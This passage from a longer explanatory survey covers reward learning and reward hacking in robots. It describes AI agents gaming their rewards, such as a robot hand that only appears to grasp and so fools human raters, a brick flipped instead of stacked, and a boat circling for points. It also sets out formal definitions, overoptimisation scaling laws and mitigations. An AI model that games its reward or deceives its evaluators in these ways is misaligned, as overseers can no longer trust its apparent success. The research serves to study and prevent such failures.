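Christiano and colleagues also tested ratings as an alternative by training the reward model on the exact total reward of each clip instead of on comparisons. This worked much worse on the robot tasks because the scale of the rewards varied a lot, which made them hard to predict. The test used perfect scores from a program, so it does not measure how well human ratings would work, but it shows that the extra information in a score can be difficult for a network to use.

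Some parts of a reward are hard to judge by eye. The standard benchmark tasks penalise large motor torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because people can't see torque in a video. Wear on the robot, one of the things Kober and colleagues had wanted designers to penalise, is similarly hard to judge from a short clip.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. In a test with synthetic comparisons, Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training. The reward model then learned only part of the true reward, and maximising that part could lead to bizarre behaviour. In the video game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training prevented this, for much the same reason that VICE keeps updating its classifier.

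### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's post describes another failure, which occurred even though people were regularly asked for comparisons. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it.

The evaluator sees a flat video, in which a hand hovering between the camera and an object can look like a hand grasping it. The evaluator therefore prefers that clip to one in which the hand is plainly somewhere else. The reward model learns to score such views highly, and reinforcement learning makes them more common. Later comparisons don't correct the mistake because the evaluator sees the same misleading view.

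In this case the reward model may predict the evaluator's answers perfectly, but the answers themselves are wrong, so a larger network or more labels from the same camera would not fix the error. VICE's remedy, labelling the policy's own states as failures, is also hard to apply here because a person has judged those states to be good. OpenAI instead added thick white lines to the scene as depth cues, which made it easier for the evaluator to judge how far the hand was from the object.

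OpenAI says that this solved the particular problem, and concludes more generally that the method can only be as good as the evaluator's sense of what correct behaviour looks like.

### Towards fewer questions

Each attempt on a physical robot takes a lot of resources, so researchers later tried to get more out of stored experience and human time. Cabi and colleagues (2019) worked with real robot arms and had people draw a curve over a video to show how well the robot was doing at each moment. Each "reward sketch" ranks many moments of an attempt against each other, whereas an ordinary comparison ranks only two clips.

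PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) reduced the number of comparisons needed in simulation. Before requesting any comparisons, the robot explores without a task, so that the first clips show varied behaviour and not just random twitching. PEBBLE also stores past experience and recalculates the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes, so the policy can learn again from movements the robot has already made.

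PEBBLE became a standard baseline. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) followed PEBBLE's schedule of 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps on simulated manipulation tasks, for a total of 5,000 comparisons over 500,000 steps. They used 1,000 comparisons for a walking quadruped and 500 for a two-legged walker. A program made these comparisons using the true reward. A person making one comparison every four seconds would need about five and a half hours to make 5,000.

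### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons it has not seen. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a model can pass this check and still train a policy that fails. They call this failure reward misidentification. It often involves causal confusion, in which the model relies on something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the training data.

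Tien and colleagues' main experiment used three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They mixed different amounts of random action into a policy trained on the true reward, which gave 324 trajectories ranging from expert to useless. A program compared every pair using the true reward, giving 52,326 error-free comparisons. They fitted a reward model to these, trained a new policy on it for a million steps, and averaged the results over three runs.

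| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward | Learned reward given to each policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that the learned reward was higher for the bad policy than for the successful one in all three tasks. Training had therefore optimised the learned reward. If reinforcement learning had simply failed to find good behaviour, the successful policy would still have scored higher.

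With the feeding robot, the learned reward went wrong because the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training trajectories. If the spoon's position is measured along a line through the head, with −10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and +10 cm behind it, the reward should fall with distance from zero in either direction. On the approach from the front, a higher number always meant a closer spoon, so a reward that simply rises with the number fits those trajectories well. But that reward is highest when the spoon has moved past the mouth and behind the head.

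In Reacher, fast movement happened to coincide with slightly higher reward in the training data. The policy learned to fold the arm and spin it at speeds absent from the training trajectories. The reward model correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach, but it gave the spinning folded arm a very high score.

More comparisons helped on only some tasks. Increasing the number from 780 to 52,326 raised success at feeding from 5.7% to 60.3%, but success at itch scratching stayed below 2%. On a fourth task, the simulated runner Half-Cheetah, the larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

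They varied the conditions to find the causes:

- Removing inputs that had no bearing on the true reward, such as joint speeds in Reacher, greatly improved the policy. In feeding it did not, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward really does depend on.
- Hiding the food from the reward model cut success at feeding from 97.3% to 4.0% in a setting where preference learning otherwise worked. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.
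- Adding simulated human error to the answers sharply reduced the policy's performance while test accuracy stayed high. Some models with 99.5% accuracy gave worse policies than models with 98.5%.
- Telling the reward model outright whether a scratch had taken place greatly improved itch scratching. With only positions and forces as inputs, the model had failed to learn what counts as a scratch, even though they contained the necessary information.

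A larger network could make the problem harder to notice. The larger of two models was closer than the smaller one to the true reward on the trajectories used to fit it, but further away on the states that the policy reached during reinforcement learning.

Tien and colleagues also tried two repairs. They first penalized the policy for moving away from the training data, which a second network detected. The policy exploited errors in that network too, and performance got worse. Like Christiano and colleagues, they then collected new comparisons from the current policy, but after 50 rounds the policies were still poor.

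This second result conflicts with the 2017 finding that asking questions throughout training prevents exploitation. On Reacher, Christiano and colleagues came close to the true reward with 700 comparisons spread over training, while Tien and colleagues found that 52,326 comparisons collected in advance were not enough. Timing therefore seems to matter, but asking new questions during training is not guaranteed to prevent exploitation. Tien and colleagues call their test of new questions preliminary, and all their experiments used simulated robots and programmed answers. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) studies the same problem under the name reward confusion.

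### Starting from a reward that is nearly right

Cao and colleagues reduce the need for comparisons by bringing back the hand-written reward as a first guess. Their reward is a sum:

r(s, a) = r⁰(s, a) + r′(s, a, r⁰(s, a))

The prior r⁰ stays fixed. It can be a simple formula such as the negative distance from hand to object, code written by a language model, or a reward inferred from demonstrations. Comparisons train only the correction r′, which can range from −1 to 1. The prior makes the robot start by moving towards the object, which gives people more meaningful clips to judge.

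In simulated manipulation, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% when it received five comparisons at a time instead of 50. With a hand-written or language-model prior, the new method's success rate stayed at or above 85%. The prior alone never exceeded 60% in a separate test, so much of the method's success still depended on the comparisons. The method succeeded even when Cao and colleagues reversed the prior's sign, because r′ takes the prior's value as an input and can learn to correct the reversal.

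The hand-written prior made the method more tolerant of wrong answers, but its success rate still fell sharply as errors increased. When 10% of the answers were wrong, the method succeeded at pressing a button 98.8% of the time, against 16.0% for a preference-learning baseline without the prior. When 15% were wrong, the rates were 46.0% and 2.3%.

Five volunteers also answered 400 questions about a simulated window-opening task, and the new method learned faster than PEBBLE. The interface showed them the cumulative reward of each clip as a reference, so the experiment is a weaker test of unaided human judgment.

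Cao and colleagues then ran their policies on a physical Franka arm. On the hardest task, picking up a block and moving it to a target, their policy succeeded 95% of the time after 800,000 training steps in simulation, while PEBBLE's never succeeded. On a simple reaching task, their policy's final success rate was 100% and PEBBLE's was 95%. The policies and rewards were learned in simulation, where a program answered the comparisons instead of people, so the results show that the learned movements transfer to hardware but not how many human comparisons a physical robot would need.

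### More than one kind of better

A person's choice between two robot attempts may not reveal a conflict between goals such as speed and tidiness. If one attempt at setting a table is quick but careless and another is slow but tidy, two people may choose differently for good reasons, but the Bradley–Terry model treats their disagreement as noise.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people name their own criteria, such as speed, safety or quality of placement, and compare two attempts on each. The reward model takes a trajectory and the name of a criterion and returns a reward for that criterion. A policy conditioned on these rewards is then trained to do well on several criteria at once.

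Torne and colleagues tested the method on four real and two simulated tasks, each with many steps. It outperformed methods that used success labels or a single overall preference by 38 percentage points. This is stronger evidence for physical robots than results from the simulated benchmarks. Separate criteria also remove one source of contradictory labels, but they can't by themselves rule out misidentification. If every careful attempt in the data was also slow, a reward meant for carefulness could actually reward slowness.

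RAPL (2024) uses people's preferences at an earlier stage, to adjust how a network represents camera images. The reward then measures how closely the robot's behaviour resembles preferred behaviour in that representation. Liang and colleagues list RAPL as a method for aligning features with preferences. It aims to need fewer labels, because the network has already been trained on images and has to learn only which visual differences matter to people. Its tests included a physical robot arm.

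### Tuning the policy without a separate reward model

Preferences can also change a policy directly. This is attractive for vision-language-action models (VLAs), large robot policies that take images and an instruction and output movements. They have already learned from demonstrations how to move, so the comparisons only need to make some of those movements more likely than others.

The method comes from language models, where it is known as direct preference optimisation. It starts from a common training goal, which is to increase the reward while staying close to the original policy π₀. A constant β sets how strongly to discourage departures. If each action has a certain outcome, the best policy π for a reward R satisfies

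R(τ) = β log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) + constant

The reward of a trajectory is thus a measure of how much more likely the tuned policy makes it. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]))

The constant cancels, as Z did before. Training can now adjust the policy itself until this formula fits the recorded choices. With β = 1, if the policy has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the formula gives a 0.8 chance that a person prefers A.

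GRAPE (2024) applies a version of this to whole trajectories of a VLA, in simulation and on real robots. It ranks the trajectories with computed scores, so a person doesn't have to compare every pair. Liang and colleagues describe it as combining reward code written by a language model with other judgments. Someone or something still has to write the scores, and the policy will learn any errors that affect the ranking. RL-VLM-F has a vision-language model make the comparisons, and Robometer trains one to output preferences along with progress and success.

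Direct tuning leaves no separate reward network for reinforcement learning to exploit over millions of steps, but it can still learn from a misleading choice. If the labeler prefers a clip in which the robot's hand only seems to hold an object, the update makes that movement more likely.

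## How reward hacking was documented and defined, 2016 to 2024

A robot can fool both a success classifier and a human rater by finding a view that only looks like success. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued that such failures have general causes, and that researchers should study them together instead of blaming each one on a careless designer. Over the next eight years, researchers collected cases, defined the problem mathematically and began to measure when it gets worse.

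### An imaginary cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues illustrated reward hacking with a fictional robot that cleans an office. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes or cover the mess with something opaque. If it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes. A designer might also reward the robot for using bleach, since more cleaning uses more bleach, but the robot could then pour bleach down the drain.

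The bleach example illustrates Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Amodei and colleagues list Goodhart's law as one of six causes of reward hacking. Two of the others matter particularly for robots. A robot usually perceives only part of the scene, so its reward depends on what its sensors detect rather than on the actual state of the room. The reward is also computed in a sensor or a computer, which a sufficiently capable robot could tamper with.

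They distinguish reward hacking from negative side effects, such as knocking over a vase on the way to the goal. With a negative side effect, the robot does the task, but the reward omits something else the designer cares about.

Among other remedies, Amodei and colleagues suggested combining several rewards, capping the maximum reward, and planting "trip wires", deliberate loopholes that raise an alarm when the robot uses them. They also suggested training the reward model in advance and then freezing it so that the robot can't influence it, but noted that the model then can't be corrected later. This is a serious drawback, because policies have learned to exploit fixed classifiers and fixed preference models. The paper contains no experiments, and its cleaning robot is hypothetical.

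### The arm that flipped the brick

The best-known robot case comes from Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They trained a simulated Jaco arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. A sparse reward for the finished stack taught the arm nothing, so they added shaping rewards. In the finished version, the arm earned the following at each time step:

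- 0.125 for having its fingers around the first brick
- 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 cm above the table
- 1 for having the bricks stacked
- smaller, gradually rising amounts for moving towards the brick and then towards the stack

The second item, the grasping reward, was based on the idea that a brick can be that high only if the arm is holding it. In an earlier version, the arm flipped the brick over instead, and Popov and colleagues explain that the reward used "the wrong reference point on the brick". In *Specification gaming*, a post from the same company, DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) identify the point as the brick's bottom face. This face normally lies on the table, but flipping the brick puts it on top, so the arm can raise the face without lifting the brick.

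The two accounts don't match completely. According to the post, the reward counted only when the arm was not touching the brick, which would be an odd condition for a grasping reward. The original paper covers the episode in part of one sentence and a video, and doesn't give the faulty formula.

Two other failures appear in the same sentence. In one, the arm learned a grip that was useless for stacking. In the other, it held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

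Popov and colleagues also eliminated the intermediate rewards by using an existing example of the movement, as with the ball in the cup. They started each attempt at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so some attempts began with the stack almost finished. With only the reward for stacking, every training run then succeeded within a million time steps, less than an hour on 16 simulated robots.

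### What the early catalogue contains

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases of what they call specification gaming, from existing lists and from contributors. Their post describes three cases involving robots, all simulated. The table also includes the cleaning robot and a boat race from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which the reward was the game's score for hitting targets along the course.

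| Case | Setting | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot closes its eyes | Imagined | Thought experiment by Amodei and colleagues |
| Boat circles in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets, and never finishes the race | Video game | First-hand account by OpenAI, with a score about 20% above human players' |
| Arm flips a brick instead of stacking it | Simulated robot | First-hand but brief, without the faulty formula |
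| Hand hovers between camera and object | Simulated robot | First-hand account with a video clip |
| Walking robot hooks its legs together and slides along the ground | Simulated robot | A 2019 video by the programmer Code Bullet, with no paper |

The walking robot exploited an error in the simulated physics. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases still matter for real machines, because designers also make false assumptions about the real world.

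A collection like this shows that reward hacking takes many forms but not how often it happens, because people report the striking cases without counting the uneventful training runs. It is also weak evidence about reward hacking on physical robots. The Sawyer arm that moved its gripper to the target without draping the cloth is a much less dramatic but better-documented physical case.

### When two rewards can disagree

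Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward and J₂(π) its expected return under another. The two rewards are hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ thus raises one return and lowers the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, so improving a policy's proxy return never lowers its true return.

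Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. The owner would prefer the two rooms, so the rewards are hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, and the robot always either cleans a room or doesn't, no such conflict exists, and the owner can safely leave the kitchen out of the proxy.

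This safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Consider three of its policies under the second proxy:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Clean only the attic | 1 | 1 |

The proxy and true rewards don't rank any two rows in opposite orders, but they are still hackable if the robot can choose at random. A robot that tosses a coin to decide between cleaning the attic and cleaning nothing averages 0.5 on both rewards. Compared with cleaning the kitchen, this policy raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5.

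Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over all stochastic policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one is trivial, giving every policy the same return, or both rank all policies identically. This is because a policy's return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it. With these frequencies as coordinates, each nontrivial reward function has a direction in which its return rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small step raises the return under one function and lowers it under the other, and stochastic policies allow a small step in any direction.

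Potential-based shaping passes this test, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Most other simplifications of a reward fail.

### Does the theorem cover policies nobody would train?

Skalse and colleagues showed that the theorem still holds when restricted to policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score, or to policies that are almost deterministic. The first result addresses the objection that an engineer may not care whether two poor policies are in the wrong order, since training moves towards policies with a high proxy reward. The theorem holds in both cases because the restricted sets still leave room for small changes to a policy in every direction.

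Restricting the robot to a finite list of policies helps. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, then any true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. But this result doesn't cover a neural network whose weights can vary continuously, because its possible policies don't form a finite list.

This reply is limited because the theorem counts any conflict between the rewards, however small and regardless of whether training would encounter it. It also treats conflicts in both directions alike. A dishwashing robot could in principle earn a low dishwashing score while solving climate change, which makes the rewards hackable but should not worry anyone. Skalse and colleagues give this example themselves, call their definition "arguably too strict", and suggest counting only losses above some threshold or weighting conflicts by how likely training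 is to encounter them.

The theorem therefore implies that a designer can't establish that an imperfect reward is safe to optimise without limit just by inspecting it. It doesn't imply that a given robot will misbehave. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train policies in a controlled setting and validating the policies before deployment.

### More capable agents and sudden shifts

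To test how often imperfect proxies do harm, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed proxies and trained agents of different sizes on them. They used four simulated environments: highway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. None was a robot task, and the nearest thing to a robot was a simulated self-driving car.

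In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden. In the clearest example, a self-driving car had to merge onto a busy highway. The true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was average speed. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway kept their speed, so the average speed rose, but the passengers on the ramp waited indefinitely.

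Longer training, finer control over actions and better observations also lowered the true reward in the environments where Pan and colleagues varied them. The proxy and true rewards were still positively correlated in most cases. A proxy that agrees well with the true reward on ordinary behaviour may therefore still be unsafe to optimise.

Some of the five failures depend on how one defines the goal. In the insulin task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the "true" reward was the cost of treatment to a poorer patient. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, which Pan and colleagues counted as misalignment. In a Riverraid task, however, larger networks generally did better on both rewards.

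There is less evidence of such jumps in robots. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated Half-Cheetah that learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. Sudden shifts would be especially problematic on physical robots, because tests of a weaker policy would not show what a stronger one might do.

### How far to optimise a learned reward

Even without a jump, optimising a learned reward for too long can undo the earlier gains. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large reward model stood in for the human and supplied the "gold" score. They used its comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then trained a language model to score highly on a proxy.

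They measured how far training had moved the policy from its starting point using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If d is its square root, the gain in the gold score under reinforcement learning follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at d ≈ 2.7 and is back at its starting value by d ≈ 7.4, while the proxy score can keep rising. The best moment to stop comes well before the proxy score levels off, and the proxy score alone doesn't reveal it.

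Larger proxy models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A KL divergence penalty, which language-model developers commonly use to limit reward hacking, had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion but did not over-optimise more, which seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' findings. Both models peaked at almost the same distance. The experiments compared only these two policy sizes, and both models started from extensive pretraining. Policy size may therefore matter less when training starts from competent behaviour, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

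*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula also fits methods that tune the policy directly on preferences, with another language model's judgments standing in for the gold score. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without a separate reward network. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a law that includes the amount of preference data used to train the proxy. It explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments and fits better than the alternatives they tried.

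All these curves describe language models, and their constants don't carry over to robots. The distance measure may not carry over either, because a robot acts many times in a row, and small changes to its actions can add up to a very different situation.

### Judging a policy against one that people already accept

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) built that difference into a new definition of reward hacking. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and call a reward a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Average speed is a correlated proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes among human drivers, but the correlation breaks down when cars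 park on the ramp, which human drivers rarely do.

The definition leads to a guarantee. Measure each gain over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy's occupancy measure, meaning how often it visits states and takes actions, differs from the base policy's. With r = 0.9, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.63. If χ² is 9 instead, the bound is −0.34, so the true reward could fall.

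Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for changes in the occupancy measure from the proxy reward. The usual penalty for language models measures only changes in the choice of action in each state. In the insulin simulator, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy each time receives only a small penalty of the usual kind, but the patient's glucose eventually leaves the healthy range.

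The table compares the two penalties by the true reward they produced, as the median of five runs. Higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions (KL) | Penalty on occupancy (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
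| Tomato-watering robot on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the occupancy penalty improved results more clearly. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which a designer without access to the true reward would have to guess. The insulin experiment uses patient health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritizes cost, reversing the roles that Pan and colleagues gave the two rewards.

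By this threshold, a Lego arm that flips the brick instead of stacking it has not hacked its reward, because it does no worse than an untrained arm, which never stacks a brick. Flipping counts as reward hacking only if the base policy can already stack. The definition therefore suits improving a working policy better than learning from scratch.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets around the 2022 theorem in a similar way. It shows that a repaired reward is unhackable relative to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for the repaired reward. This guarantee is much weaker than the original definition required, but it covers the comparison that matters most when deciding whether to replace the old policy.

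### Treating the written reward as evidence

The penalty keeps a robot near familiar behaviour but does not help it infer what its designer intended. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, had earlier proposed that the robot should infer this intent from the reward it was given. A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, so the reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations but poor evidence elsewhere.

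In one example, a robot has to reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. The designer never thought of lava, so the reward gives it a weight of zero. A robot that optimizes this reward as written will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the training environment. If w* is the list of true weights and w̃ the list that the designer wrote, the probability of writing w̃ is

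P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

where φ̃ is the average amount of each feature that a robot following w̃ would collect in training, and β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this around and gives a probability for every possible w*. Since the training environment has no lava, a true weight of −10 on lava explains the designer's choice just as well as a weight of zero. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava, and it plans cautiously, for example by choosing the route with the best worst case.

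Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation on a grid they call Lavaland. In one test, lava appeared for the first time after training. In another, two sensors that had always agreed began to conflict, with one registering some cells as the target and the other registering them as grass. The literal robot drove through the lava and went to the ambiguous cells, while the robot using the new method avoided the lava and chose a target on which both sensors agreed. In harder versions, the designer had provided no lava feature, and the robot had to detect the unfamiliar terrain from raw measurements. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the new method substantially outperformed the literal one.

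Grid worlds are far simpler than a robot's surroundings, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the results as promising "on toy problems". The exact calculation requires working out how the robot would behave under every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by sampling rewards, or by treating the behaviour that w̃ produces in training as demonstrations for maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also assumes that Bayesian inference over the possible true rewards is feasible, but this inference is much harder when the reward is a neural network than when it is a short list of weights.

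Designers also have to define caution, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several options, including the worst case for each state, the worst case for a whole trajectory, and a comparison with familiar features. A very cautious robot may refuse to cross a harmless new carpet because, like lava, it is unfamiliar.

Inverse reward design also depends on the reward having worked in training. The Lego arm flipped its brick in the environment its designers had written the reward for, so the method would treat the flipping as evidence of what they wanted unless they noticed the mistake and rewrote the reward.

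## Rewards written for simulators, by engineers and by language models, 2017 to 2026

Inverse reward design treats a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, but most engineers train a policy on it, watch the result and revise the reward to fix whatever went wrong. Learned rewards did not displace this practice, least of all for walking robots, because simulators made each round of revision easy. Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, noted that engineers can easily tune a learning algorithm in simulation, but that doing so on a legged robot may be prohibitively expensive because extensive trial and error can damage it.

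In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) simulated 4,096 copies of the four-legged robot ANYmal on a single graphics processor. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and under 20 for slopes, stairs and obstacles, where earlier projects had needed between 12 and 120 hours. In those 20 minutes the simulated robots together collected about 34 days of walking experience. An engineer who dislikes the result can change a reward weight and retrain the robot in under 20 minutes.

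### A walking reward, term by term

The robot in that project had to follow commands for its forward, sideways and turning speed. Its reward was a weighted sum of nine terms. In the table, φ(x) = exp(−|x|²/0.25), which is 1 when the error x is zero and falls towards 0 as the error grows. Each weight is multiplied by the length of a time step.

| Term | Formula | Weight | What it discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
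| Forward and sideways speed | φ(commanded − actual) | 1 | Standing still, drifting |
| Turning speed | φ(commanded − actual) | 0.5 | Turning too little or too much |
| Vertical speed | −(speed)² | 4 | Bouncing |
| Roll and pitch speed | −(speed)² | 0.05 | Rocking |
| Joint motion | −(acceleration)² − (speed)² | 0.001 | Jerky legs |
| Joint torque | −(torque)² | 0.00002 | Wasted effort, strain on the motors |
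| Change in target joint positions | −(rate of change)² | 0.25 | Rapidly changing commands |
| Collisions | −(number of collisions) | 0.001 | Hitting things with knees or shanks |
| Time feet spend in the air | sum of (air time − 0.5 s) | 2 | Short, shuffling steps |

A robot that is 0.5 m/s off its commanded speed loses 63% of the first reward. Moving up or down at 0.5 m/s brings a penalty of 4 × 0.25 = 1, equal to the reward for perfect speed tracking. At the published weight, the penalty for a collision is only a thousandth of that. Touching the ground with the body has a more severe consequence, because it ends the attempt.

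None of the terms prescribes a gait. The policies always ended up trotting, but Rudin and colleagues report that the robots often dragged a leg or held the body unreasonably high or low. Adjusting the reward weights fixed these problems. The same reward then worked for an older ANYmal and for one carrying an arm. The lighter Unitree A1 needed smaller torque penalties, and the two-legged Cassie walked only after the team added a reward for standing on one foot.

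Later reward lists are often longer. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) gives a quadruped five rewards and nine penalties, while *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses four rewards and twelve penalties for a small humanoid. Both score which feet move together, a choice Rudin and colleagues had left to the policy, and both penalize feet that slide along the ground. The two lists share many formulas but weight them differently. Following the commanded speed counts about 3 times as much as smooth action in the quadruped's reward and about 13 times as much in the humanoid's. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) keeps a separate set of weights for each of seven quadrupeds.

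Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, describe rewards of more than 20 terms as common and brittle. They trained two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and Booster T1, with fewer than ten. Besides tracking speed, their terms guide the height of the swinging foot, keep the torso upright and the feet parallel, discourage extreme poses and abrupt commands, and reward the robot for each time step it stays up. Some of the engineering moved from the reward terms to the training procedure. An attempt ends when anything but a foot touches the ground, mirrored training data encourages a symmetrical walk, and the penalties start small and grow as the robot learns to stay up for longer.

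### How experts write rewards

Engineers usually design rewards by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward that way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same for all eight driving publications whose researchers described their process. Only one of the ten papers it examined closely had published its reward, discount factor, time step and stopping conditions in full.

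Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design a reward for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its goal is to spend as many of 200 time steps as possible without hunger. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

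Fifty-three percent of participants submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts. One participant gave the agent 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever, even though its ranking of the four situations seems sensible. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 at every step, while an agent that goes for food risks getting thirsty far from the water and losing 1 per step on the way back.

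Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. They knew the theory but repeated the mistake from the bicycle example. Almost all of them (97%) also shaped their reward, although every available algorithm could learn from a reward for reaching the goal alone.

A second problem is overfitting, in which a reward works only with the algorithm and settings its designer used. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards on the grid with a simple learning algorithm. One reward gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.8, agents spent about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps without hunger, but with 0.99 they spent only about 13,000. The rankings of all 5,196 rewards under the two discount factors had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order. In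 the study with people, 15 of the 22 participants who could be assessed had tried a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one standard algorithm.

An hour's work on a toy problem does not show how many such errors would remain after months of engineering. Seo and colleagues report that their short list worked with three algorithms on both humanoids, so a reward can carry over. But the grid results still mean that comparing algorithms on one shared reward may favour whichever algorithm the reward was tuned for. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes checking a reward by comparing its ranking of behaviours with a person's, which helps only if the person's stated preferences are their real ones.

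### Recorded motion and limits instead of penalties

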